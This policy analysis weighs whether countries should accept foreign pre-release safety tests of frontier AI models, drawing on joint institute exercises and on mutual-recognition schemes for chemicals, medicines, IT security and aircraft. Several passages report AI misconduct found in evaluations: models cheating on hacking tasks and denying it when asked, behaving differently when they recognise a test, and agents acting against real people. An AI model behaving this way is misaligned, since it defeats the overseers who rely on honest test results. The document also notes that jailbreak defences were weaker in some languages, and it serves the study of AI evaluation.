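A developer that wanted a single launch date for all five countries would have to wait for the last result, and by the table's figures it would skip the whole group. If it could launch in each country as soon as that country's test ended, the waits would be 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 weeks, and the costs would be £8.6 million, £9.2 million, £9.8 million, £10.4 million and £11 million. With £10 million to gain in each country, it would enter the first three and skip the last two because of their place in the queue, even though their tests were no harder than the others.

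The White House proposed a queue of this kind in September, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American testers go first. The June executive order allows up to 30 days for the American test. If that test took all 30 days and AISI had to wait for it to end before starting a three-week test, AISI would finish on day 51. If both tests started together, AISI would finish on day 21 and add nothing to the wait.

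Testing at the same time also has drawbacks. The developer has to support five teams at once, when its best engineers may be busy preparing the launch. If one team finds a flaw in the second week and the developer retrains the model, the other four are testing a version that it won't release. They would then have to check the new version, though if the change was small, a few days of automated checks might be enough instead of another full round.

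### Whether developers would really leave

In the model, leaving is a simple calculation, but a developer also gains from threatening to leave even if it doesn't intend to. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the coming AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. Earlier that spring, Italy's data protection authority had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy, then brought it back about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and new age checks. The Italian regulator was enforcing European data law, but it acted without waiting for the rest of the EU.

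Meta did carry out its threat. By GovAI's count, it delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and about 15% in Britain, the highest rates of the four companies. Part of the reason may be that Meta gave its Llama models away, so it lost few direct sales by keeping one out of Europe, whereas OpenAI would have lost paying subscribers. A government should therefore consider what a company would lose by leaving when it threatens to do so. By that measure, developers of free open-weight models have the least reason to accept a foreign test.

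Competition makes it harder for a developer to leave a country. If OpenAI pulled out of Britain over a three-week test, Google could complete the test and win OpenAI's customers. OpenAI could lose some of them permanently, and the model's V for a single product doesn't include that loss. Threats to leave would be more credible if all the large developers refused the test together, and they might be tempted to, because each would worry about precedent. A test that costs £8 million in one country would cost £400 million if fifty countries each required their own version. A developer might therefore give up a small but profitable market to discourage the other 49 from requiring their own tests.

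The US government could also make the decision for the developer, as it did with Fable 5 in June. Reynolds's warning is more plausible as a prediction about the White House than about OpenAI's commercial decisions. A country that fears American retaliation would do better to get American consent to the test beforehand than to shorten it by a few weeks.

### What users and defenders lose by waiting

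The entry model also leaves out the harms and benefits of delay for the country itself. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites OECD-based estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. A country that waits a few weeks for a new model loses only a small part of such a gain, because its companies can keep using the old one. But Business Quarter notes that British organisations increasingly get AI through software subscriptions and cloud services, so a rule on the provider could delay products in many industries at once.

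Waiting can also spare users some trouble, because other countries can learn from what goes wrong when a model comes out first in America. Fable 5, for example, was available for only three days before the American order, and it came back with a better filter about three weeks after its launch. A country that had kept the model off its market for those three weeks would have lost only three days of use. But it could not have tested the model for most of that time, because the order also shut out foreign testers.

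This kind of caution works for harm that a model does to its users, such as bad medical advice or an agent that deletes a company's files. It does little about attackers abroad, who can use the new model against British targets from the day it comes out. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic analysis of holding back open-weight models, focuses on a similar question of who has to wait. According to the paper, DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 made an adequate substitute easier to get for several kinds of user, and so shortened any advantage an American developer could gain by withholding a model.

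According to the same analysis, Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 through its own servers on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. A government that started a three-week test that day would have finished on 6 August, 10 days after anyone could download the model.

Defenders may suffer most from a delay. Constantin reports that Metreweli described them as racing to patch flaws found by AI before attackers could exploit them. Smith cites a case from October, when someone used OpenAI's tools to find a vulnerability in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate is used in 70% of websites. Smith concludes that Britain needs the best foreign models quickly.

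The PHP case only partly supports that conclusion, because PHP's maintainers publish their fixes for everyone and British websites benefit no matter who finds the flaw. Britain's own access to a model matters more for software that few foreigners will examine, such as the systems that run its benefits payments or a regional water company. For those systems, even a few weeks without a model that attackers already have could be dangerous.

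A testing law could make an exception for such work. The National Cyber Security Centre and the operators of essential services could use a new model while the public waited for the test result, much as Anthropic gave Mythos to selected partners before anyone else. The government would have to choose those users carefully, since they would be running a powerful model that government testers had not finished examining. The exception would not help if the developer had already decided to stay out of the country.

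## What a second country's test adds

A second test takes a developer time and money, so a host country should first ask how likely that test is to find a danger that the home country's testers missed. That depends on how good each country's testers are and whether both groups tend to miss the same dangers.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

Let m1 be the share of real dangers that the first tester misses, and m2 the share that the second misses. The correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0 if a miss by one tester makes a miss by the other no more likely. If two equally good testers miss exactly the same dangers, it is 1. The probability that both miss a danger is:

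m1·m2 + ρ√(m1(1−m1)m2(1−m2))

The first term is the probability if the two testers were independent, and the second adds the effect of shared blind spots. The table applies the formula to a first tester that misses 30% of dangers. The rates are invented, because nobody has a full list of any model's dangers to measure a tester against.

| Second tester | m2 | ρ | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, independent | 30% | 0 | 9% |
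| Equally good, some shared blind spots | 30% | 0.5 | 19.5% |
| Equally good, same blind spots | 30% | 1 | 30% |
| Much weaker, independent | 60% | 0 | 18% |

If one tester misses 30% of dangers, adding a second, equally skilled tester whose misses are independent cuts the share that both miss to 9%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share is 19.5%, so the second test does half as much good. A weaker second tester that misses 60% of dangers, but independently, brings the share down to 18%. A small institute can therefore add something to an American test by checking what the Americans do not, but repeating the American test adds little.

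Two testers can also compare their lists to estimate how many weaknesses both missed. Suppose each finds 20 weaknesses in a model, and 10 of these are the same. The first tester found half of the weaknesses on the second's list, so if the two worked independently, it probably found about half of all the weaknesses in the model. That suggests a total of about 40, of which the two have found 30 and missed 10. If they tend to miss the same weaknesses, the true total is higher.

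More testers also mean more false alarms. Suppose ten countries test a safe model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, independently of the others. The chance that all ten clear it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so if any one country could block the model everywhere, it would be blocked about 40% of the time. Most host countries can block a model only in their own market, so in practice 40% is the chance that at least one country goes without a safe model. Requiring at least two countries to agree on a block would reduce the chance of blocking a safe model to about 9%, but it would also let through dangers that only one country's testers could find.

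Countries can avoid much of this trade-off by sharing findings widely while letting fewer countries block a release. If Kenyan testers find a prompt that gets harmful instructions out of a model, American testers can run the same prompt, which will often expose a false alarm. Rechecking can't catch a danger that no tester has noticed, which is the better reason for having several testers.

### The American and British tests of 2024

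In late 2024 the American and British institutes each tested the same two models before their release. Both models are long out of date, but the reports are still among the most detailed public accounts of two governments testing the same model.

The first model that both US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI tested was Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each institute ran its own tests, and they discussed methods and findings together (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). UK AISI used 47 hacking tasks, 32 of them privately written, partly to keep the answers out of the model's training data. A task counted as solved if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts. Sonnet solved 90% of the tasks suited to a technical person with no security training, compared with 82% for the best of the other models tested. On tasks for a security apprentice, it solved 36%, compared with 29%. US AISI used Cybench, a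 set of 40 tasks from public hacking competitions, and also allowed ten attempts. Sonnet solved 32.5% of these, slightly less than the best other model's 35%.

Sonnet did better than its rival in the British tests and worse in the American ones, but by only one task each time. It solved one more of the 14 British apprentice tasks, and 13 of the 40 American tasks (32.5%) compared with its rival's 14 (35%). Neither result was strong evidence of a difference between the models.

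The second model, OpenAI's o1, produced the opposite pattern. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that it solved 45% of the American tasks, against 35% for the best other model. On the British tasks, it scored 79% at the easier level, against 90% for the best other model, and tied at 46% on the apprentice tasks. An official with only the American figures would have thought that o1 had moved ahead in hacking, which the British figures did not show. The early version that the institutes received had trouble calling software tools and formatting its answers. Both teams adapted their software to cope and warned that their error bars did not cover the effect of such choices.

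Besides scoring Sonnet a second time, the British testers measured how much human help it needed on a few tasks it had failed, by giving it hints or correcting its steps by hand. This is closer to how a criminal would use the model. In biology, the second test added nothing that outsiders could see, because the British withheld their findings. The Americans published Sonnet's results on five sets of public laboratory questions, so a third country reading the report would have seen only one government's findings on the most sensitive subject.

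### The international network's exercises

Ten governments, counting the EU as one, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its joint exercises are mainly meant to compare methods, and they have mostly used models that were already public. They therefore provide little evidence of what a host country would find before a release, but they are a good way to learn how far competent testers agree.

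The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a pilot in late 2024 in which American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. On a set of school arithmetic problems, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the United States'. The teams compared code and transcripts and found that they had set different limits on the length of answers and extracted the final answers differently. After Singapore corrected for these differences, the model's score in its test rose to 96.2%.

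On a reading test, Britain scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the United States at 82.7, and the testers could not close the gap by debugging. The American testers had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining their prompts. Each score was correct for the prompts used.

Nine members, without the United States, then tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and had people grade the answers in each language. On average the graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of English, but defences against jailbreaks were much weaker in some. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at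 least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreak attempts acceptably. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 percentage points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

The same nine members went on to test agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Human graders passed the larger model on 46% of tasks on average and the smaller on 23%. The larger model was safer in English than in the other languages, but the smaller was not. The failures reflect both unsafe behaviour and lack of ability, since about 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed because the agent could not carry them out. Small differences between languages mean little, because each model had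 only one run per language and translation errors broke some of the simulated tools.

In the hacking part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open models 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each, and changed one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference, and doubling the budget (the amount of text a model could process on a task) hardly helped. The choice of task set mattered most. These results are mildly reassuring for a country that wants to use another's tests, but the models were weak at the harder tasks and may have had no further ability for a larger budget to reveal. AISI's warning in July 2026 that tests with small budgets understate hacking ability suggests that stronger models are more sensitive to budget.

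The closest thing to a controlled comparison of two governments' testing is a test that Singapore and South Korea ran on agents doing office work, such as handling refunds and setting up accounts for new staff. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that both countries' institutes used the same 11 scenarios and the same three models, with ten runs of each.

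| | Singapore: runs with no data-handling failure | Korea: same measure | Singapore: safety checks the agent never reached | Korea: same measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 57% | 35% | 4.5% | 16.4% |
| Model B | 36% | 14% | 12.1% | 18.3% |
| Model C | 14% | 3% | 26% | 82% |

Both institutes ranked the models in the same order, but their scores differed widely. The institutes attributed the gap to differences in set-up and in the software around the models. Under a hypothetical shared rule admitting only agents that were fully safe in at least half of their runs, Model A would have passed in Singapore and failed in Korea.

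The two institutes' results look closer than they were if we instead count individual safety checks. Model C passed 64% of these checks in Singapore and 60% in Korea, but the Korean figure comes from only 47 checks, compared with 293 in Singapore, because in Korea the agent rarely got far enough to leak anything.

### Parallel tests in 2026

American and British testers have also examined some of the same Chinese open-weight models this year. In May, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026). UK AISI found that V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

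The estimates can both be right, because CAISI's combines hacking with coding, science, reasoning and mathematics, while the British one covers only hacking. CAISI (2026) also assessed GLM-5.2 and judged its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The AI Security Institute reports that when the two institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3 in July, they agreed that it trailed the leading American closed models in hacking.

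The British results offer some reassurance to third countries that suspect CAISI of favouring American companies. Britain has less reason to promote those companies, though AISI needs their goodwill. A second tester with different interests is useful even if it uses similar methods, because these countries worry about bias as well as skill.

### Why competent testers get different scores

Elicitation explains much of the variation, as the reading test in the pilot showed. It can also inflate a score. If testers refine their prompts on the same tasks they use for scoring, the score reflects their preparation as well as the model's ability, so the AI Security Institute uses separate tasks for each.

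Giving a model tools can reverse a test's conclusion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had no tools, but better than them when it had a programming tool and biology software. The same tools made no clear difference to its answers about cloning, so testers cannot assume that adding tools always raises the score.

With more time, testers can try more of these combinations, and both 2024 reports warned that users would probably find techniques that the testers had missed. Developers also keep changing their models, so two governments that test Anthropic's Mythos a month apart may be testing different versions. AISI tested Mythos Preview soon after its launch in April 2026 and a newer version about a month later. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer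 version completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Cooling Tower also shows how much luck can matter. If the model's true success rate is 30%, a tester who tries once has a 70% chance of reporting that it cannot do the task. With ten tries, the chance of seeing no success falls to about 3%. In the network's hacking exercise, the same model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in roughly half of the tasks in the easier set. Luck also makes close rankings unreliable. The Decoder (2026) reports AISI's expert-level hacking scores as 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a gap within the margin of error.

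Test conditions change even within one institute. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after its AI agents acted against real people, and that it has since tightened the agents' internet access. Its autumn scores may therefore come from agents with fewer resources than those it tested in July.

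Scores also depend on the grader, especially when it is another AI model. In the exercise on ten languages, the AI grader's verdicts differed from those of human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In tests of agents, the verdicts differed in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language. Human graders also disagreed with each other, for example over whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

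Better instructions seem to help people and AI graders agree. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In one study reviewed in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), kappa was only 0.31 when people and an AI grader scored answers one at a time, and agreement was especially poor in Bengali and Odia. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, reports 0.64. Its 18 bilingual graders used guidelines that closely matched the AI grader's own, which probably raised the figure.

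A model may cheat to get the hidden item in a hacking task, so these tasks can be harder to grade than they seem. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI caught all five frontier models it tested cheating on hacking tasks, and that most of them would not admit it when asked. A tester who reads the transcripts and one who counts only the captured items could give the same run opposite grades. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, and in the network's exercise a few agents carried out harmful tasks while remarking that they were in a simulation.

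Two countries can agree on a test result and both be wrong. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that current tests often fail to predict how models perform in the real world. Two institutes that use the same public tasks and the same AI grader will share that failure, which makes ρ in the formula high. Using private tasks, like those the British wrote in 2024, is one way to lower ρ.

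When scores differ for such reasons, averaging them is usually a mistake. A valid high score on a dangerous ability shows that the model has it, while a low score may only show that the tester failed to bring it out. A government should therefore give most weight to the highest valid score when judging abilities, and to the most serious breach that anyone has found and can repeat when judging safeguards.

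### Which results a host could accept

Weapons knowledge and the ability to attack widely used software are equally dangerous everywhere, so a host country gains little by repeating tests for them unless it has skills or secret information that the first tester lacked. Other risks depend on a country's languages, its laws, or the systems that run it.

| Risk | What a host could accept from abroad | What it should test itself |
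|---|---|---|
| Weapons knowledge | Tests by a government with weapons expertise | Whether the model's refusals hold in local languages |
| Hacking ability | Tests on widely used software | Attacks on locally used software and infrastructure |
| Fraud and data leaks | Tests of whether agents follow planted instructions | Local scams, identity documents and payment systems |
| Elections | Studies of how persuasive the model is | False claims about local candidates and voting rules |
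| Local law | Very little | Requests that local law treats differently |

A copyright prompt from the network's tests illustrates the last row. Canadian testers translated a prompt about T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* into Cantonese and graded the answers for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. The prompt was meant to get the model to help violate copyright, but Eliot's copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so the request involved no violation there. Refusing it would have been unhelpful in Canada, though correct in a country where the copyright still ran.

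Infrastructure is easy to overlook because tests treat it as part of hacking. In 2024 British testers divided hacking skill into nine areas, including knowledge of critical national infrastructure, but did not test Sonnet in that area. A host country that accepted the overall result would have learned nothing about the risk to its power stations. The AI Security Institute has also found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area is weak evidence of a low score in another.

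Language is the hardest to sort, because people anywhere can exploit a weakness in one language. If a model refuses to discuss a pathogen in English but answers in Telugu, an attacker in London can use a translation program. Indian or Kenyan testers who find such a gap protect Americans as well as people in their own countries. They are also more likely to find it, since they can grade the answers themselves and write tasks from local experience. Kenya contributed ten new fraud tasks to the exercise on agents, including phishing and impersonation.

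This suggests that a host with a small budget should accept foreign tests of weapons knowledge and general hacking, if the testers are competent and it trusts their government, and spend its own money on testing local languages and systems. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a post by the French institute that gives compatible advice. The post recommends that testers first work out which decision a result could change, then start with light tests and go deeper only if these find something.

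A host can also accept another country's measurements without accepting its verdict. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), notes that countries' different risk thresholds can affect joint tests, and gives work by Japan and Britain on safeguards outside English as an example. Two governments might agree that a model resists 85% of jailbreak attempts and still disagree about whether that is enough for a hospital chatbot. The host can decide this without repeating the test if the first tester recorded what it did.

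## How other industries accept foreign tests

Governments already rely on foreign tests of weedkillers, medicines, network equipment and airliners, but what they accept varies. Some take another country's test data and draw their own conclusions, which requires the least trust. Others accept an inspector's report on a foreign factory, or a certificate that a product meets a written standard. A few come close to accepting another government's decision to approve a product, which requires the most trust.

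| What the importing country accepts | What it still decides for itself | Working example |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | What the results mean and whether to allow the product | Chemical safety studies |
| An inspection | Whether the inspector's findings are good enough | Medicine factories |
| A certificate | Whether the standard suits the intended use | IT security products |
| An approval | Which parts of the product to review again | Aircraft designs |

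Testers, inspectors and certifiers also need to be checked, usually through accreditation, in which a national body examines whether they are competent and impartial. Kuch and Kirmes, who both work for Germany's accreditation body, argue in *AI Certification* that accreditation lets members of the World Trade Organization treat each other's results as equal to their own. They make this sound more automatic than it is, because WTO rules ask governments to accept equivalent foreign results whenever possible but let each government judge what is equivalent. Governments that wanted a firmer promise had to negotiate it industry by industry.

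### Test data: chemical safety studies

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide has to show regulators how the pesticide affects rats, fish, bees and soil. Manufacturers put the average cost of these studies at about €21.5 million per pesticide, according to the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*. Most manufacturers want to sell in several parts of the world, and a regulator who objects to a foreign laboratory's methods can make them repeat the studies.

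In 1981, the members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, agreed to accept each other's non-clinical safety data on two conditions. *Mutual Acceptance of Data*, a short summary of the system, explains that the laboratory must follow the OECD's test guidelines, which set out how to run each type of study, and its principles of good laboratory practice. These principles cover the running of the laboratory, including how it calibrates equipment, handles animals and archives results. An inspector should be able to reconstruct a study years later from the records.

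The laboratory rules grew out of a scandal in the 1970s, when regulators were basing decisions on studies they had no way to check. American investigators found that Industrial Bio-Test, one of the country's largest testing laboratories, had invented results and replaced dead rats with live ones without recording it.

Each government now inspects its own laboratories, usually about every two years, and audits some of their finished studies. An OECD framework has allowed governments to recognise each other's inspections since 1989. A team from other countries visits each national monitoring programme about once every ten years to check its inspectors and watch them work.

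A regulator cannot reject a study merely because it is foreign, but it can reject one if the laboratory broke the rules, and it can ask the laboratory's home government to audit a study that looks suspicious. Members promise to accept tests only "for assessment purposes", in the OECD's phrase, so two governments can read the same studies and reach opposite decisions. The weedkiller atrazine left the European market in the 2000s, while American farmers kept using it on maize.

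The OECD estimates that the programme saves governments and industry about €309.5 million a year after costs, up from €177 million in its 2010 estimate. It also estimates that testing new industrial chemicals takes about 32,700 fewer animals a year. Pesticides account for about two-thirds of the money. The calculation assumes 11 new pesticides a year, each sold in an average of 3.5 regions. Without the system, the OECD assumes, each region after the first would refuse 35% of the data and the company would have to repeat those tests:

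11 × €21.5 million × 2.5 × 0.35 = €206.9 million

The 35% comes from a survey of companies, which had to guess how regulators would behave without the system. The OECD calls it conservative. If the true figure were 10%, the saving on pesticides would fall to about €59 million. The programme would still be good value, because it costs only about €8.4 million a year to run. Even at a refusal rate of 2%, the saving on pesticides alone would cover that.

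The estimate does not cover whether regulators make better decisions. In 2009 the scientist John Peterson Myers and colleagues argued that they sometimes make worse ones. American and European agencies assessing bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, had given great weight to a few industry studies because these followed good laboratory practice, although a test can be perfectly recorded and still be unlikely to find harm. The agencies had largely set aside academic studies that used more sensitive methods.

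AI testers would find the test guidelines the hardest part to copy. Testers in Singapore and South Korea gave the same agents the same 11 scenarios but got very different scores, because they had not standardized the set-up as strictly as chemists do for a feeding study.

### Inspections: medicine factories

Regulators inspect medicine factories to check that the rooms are clean, the equipment is in good condition and the records are truthful. For years, American inspectors flew to Europe to examine factories that European inspectors had already visited, and European inspectors did the same in the United States. Since 1 November 2017, each side has relied on the other's inspections of factories on its own territory.

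The two sides first had to assess each other. The European Union had one agency to examine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and recognised it in mid-2017. The FDA had to examine an authority in every member state. It had recognised eight by November 2017, the minimum needed for the agreement to start on time. One of the eight was the authority in Britain, which has since left the EU. Germany, where state governments run the inspections, was not recognised until June 2019, and Slovakia came last, on 11 July that year. The assessments took the FDA five years, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*.

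The process was also slow for animal medicines. The EU recognised the FDA for these products on 30 May 2023, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). The FDA recognised 16 member states that day and finished the last assessments on 29 May 2026.

Some benefits had to wait until the FDA had recognised every EU authority. Until then, European importers had to retest each batch of American medicine for human use, so Slovakia's assessment delayed a saving for the whole Union. A government can also trust a foreign inspector with simple work but not with difficult work. The FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* page limits Slovakia's recognition for human medicines to factories that make one chemically synthesised ingredient for drugs taken by mouth. Malta's recognition excludes sterile drugs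 and biological products.

The European Commission's *Decision No 1/2017 of the Joint Committee* (2017) sets out the agreement's terms. Under them, to accept an inspection document means "to rely on the factual findings" in it. If French inspectors report mould in a clean room, the FDA accepts that there was mould and decides for itself what to do about the factory.

An importing regulator can refuse a report, for example because it contradicts itself or because other evidence points to a serious danger, but it has to give its reasons. It can also ask for existing reports, which the other side must send within 30 days, or for a new inspection of a particular problem. If the local authority declines to inspect, the importing regulator can send its own team. Both sides keep the right to inspect in each other's territory at any time, though they agreed that such inspections should be the exception.

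Each side is responsible for auditing its own authorities and may invite the other to take part, at the visitor's expense. Either can suspend recognition of an authority whose standards fall. For example, the FDA could stop accepting reports from one country and keep the agreement with the other 26 countries.

The FDA often uses the agreement. Its *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* for the year to September 2025 lists 392 routine foreign inspections that it recognised, 368 of them in the EU and 24 in Britain, which has its own agreement. The FDA also carried out 199 routine inspections of its own in the EU that year. Those 199 include inspections of medical device factories, which the agreement does not cover, so the figure does not show how much duplication remains.

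The FDA also used 69 partner inspections when reviewing factories named in pending drug applications, more than in any earlier year, according to the FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*. These figures show that the FDA relies on European inspectors, but not whether those inspectors find as many problems as the FDA's own would have found in the same factories.

The FDA hopes to send the inspectors it frees up to riskier places. It recognised no foreign inspections that year in China or India, where it carried out 211 and 186 routine inspections itself, again including device inspections. The FDA reports that it now uses EU inspections in third countries, and since October 2025 the EU's national authorities have been able to rely, case by case, on FDA inspections outside the United States.

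The FDA took five years to assess inspectorates, much longer than any frontier model stays at the frontier. But once it had recognised the French inspectorate, it could use hundreds of French reports without reassessing the inspectorate each time. A government that wanted to rely on AISI or CAISI could likewise start assessing them before it knew which models they would test.

### Certificates: the security of IT products

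Unlike an inspection report, a certificate includes a judgment that the product meets a standard. The Common Criteria are an international standard for the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. The manufacturer first describes what the product should protect and from what kind of attacker. A licensed laboratory, usually private, tests the product against that description. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

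About thirty countries belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. More than half of them issue certificates, and the rest only accept them. Before a country can issue certificates, experts from other members watch its certification body handle real cases. Members repeat this check about every five years. A member can refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with its own law, especially where the product will protect classified information.

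The standard has seven levels of assurance. At level 2, the laboratory tests the product's functions, studies an outline of its design and tries fairly simple attacks. At level 4, it also examines source code and simulates a more capable attacker. At level 7, the developer must describe the design in formal mathematical terms and show that it meets the security requirements.

Members used to recognise certificates up to level 4. Since September 2014 they have generally recognised them only up to level 2, so a German level 4 certificate counts in Japan as level 2. They make an exception when the laboratory has tested the product against detailed requirements that members wrote together for that type of product, such as firewalls. Those requirements can include checks from as high as level 4.

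The members wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce at a reasonable cost. Simple tests come fairly close to this, because two laboratories following the same instructions should find the same missing password check. Evaluations at higher levels depend more on the skill and persistence of the people attacking the product, so one team may find a flaw that an equally careful team misses. American officials had also complained that level 4 evaluations cost too much and took so long that the product was nearly obsolete by the time it was certified. In addition, governments often want the highest levels for equipment that protects their secrets, and few would let a foreign laboratory evaluate it for them.

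A smaller group of European countries recognised each other's certificates up to level 7, but only for smart cards and similar devices, which they knew well. Their laboratories and certification bodies had worked together for years on lists of known attacks and on rules for rating how hard each attack was, and the group was small enough for its members to know each other's work. The EU has since built its own certification scheme on the Common Criteria, and that scheme has applied since February 2025.

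A buyer can still misread a certificate that everyone accepts. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received one at level 4 in 2002, under requirements that assumed a well-managed office whose users were not hostile but might break the rules carelessly or casually. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows, including Windows 2000. The laboratory had not necessarily made a mistake, since it had tested the system for a much less hostile setting than the internet. A certificate also applies to only one version of a product in one configuration, so a customer who installs an urgent security update may end up running uncertified software.

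A government that accepted a certificate for a frontier model would likewise have to check what kind of attacker the testers had simulated and whether the developer had changed the model since the tests.

### Approval: aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

Accepting another country's approval of a product is the most controversial kind of recognition. TACD, an alliance of American and European consumer groups, objects in its *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) that this hands a government's authority to foreign regulators or private firms. According to the paper, EU regulators had conceded that mutual recognition should never apply to decisions to approve products.

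Under an aviation agreement in force since 2011, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design of an American airliner, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then validates the FAA's work. EASA chooses which parts of the design to examine itself, usually new technology, unusual features and points where European rules differ, and accepts the FAA's findings on the rest. EASA issues its own certificate, so it formally keeps the decision, but it relies on the FAA's judgment for most of the aircraft. The FAA does the same for Airbus. Each agency can observe the other's internal quality audits and can act at once if it sees a danger.

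The Boeing 737 MAX went through this process in March 2017, when the FAA certified it and EASA followed. The aircraft was an updated version of a model from the 1960s, so reviewers concentrated on what had changed. One change was MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft pointing too steeply upwards. During development, Boeing had raised the amount MCAS could move the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. MCAS acted on one sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual.

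On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157. In both cases the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that MCAS had never been evaluated as a complete function in the certification documents, and that FAA staff knew too little about it to judge whether Boeing's assessment was adequate. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. About 1,500 of them did this work, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 people.

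A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that Boeing had held back important information. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would react within about four seconds. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

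The European certificate depended partly on the FAA's judgment, which depended partly on Boeing's employees and on what Boeing chose to disclose. EASA could choose which features to examine, but it chose them from a misleading description of the aircraft. A host country that tests only what the home country left out would have the same problem, because it has to know what the first tester actually examined.

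A second review did not guarantee a better result, either. Reuters reported in March 2019 that EASA had asked before certification whether pilots could always use the normal switches to adjust the tail surface that keeps the aircraft level. This question was close to the problem, because MCAS moved the same surface. EASA accepted the aircraft partly because extra procedures and training would cover the unusual cases. A full European review might have found the danger, but only if Boeing had been more open with EASA than it was with the FAA.

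Foreign authorities did better once they had evidence. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reminded pilots of an existing emergency procedure and let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019 and EASA on 12 March, before the FAA did so on 13 March.

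EASA then insisted on approving Boeing's design changes itself rather than rely on the FAA. It also reviewed the wider flight control system and flew its own tests in Canada in September 2020. The FAA let the MAX return to service on 18 November 2020, and EASA did so on 27 January 2021. The aircraft had been grounded in both the United States and Europe for about 20 months, and the extra European review kept it out of service in Europe for another ten weeks.

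As a result of the review, EASA allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, which the FAA did not, and Boeing agreed to develop another source of the reading that had failed in both crashes. In December 2022 the US Congress required that additional source, and a way to switch off false warnings, across the MAX fleet, so European pressure will probably protect American passengers too. The timetable for these changes starts when the FAA certifies the larger MAX 10.

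Patrick Ky, then EASA's director, told the European Parliament in January 2021 that the agency would examine American projects more closely and form its own view of their safety. The agreement with the United States stayed in force. Congress also changed the home country's system with a December 2020 law that required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and limited what the FAA could delegate.

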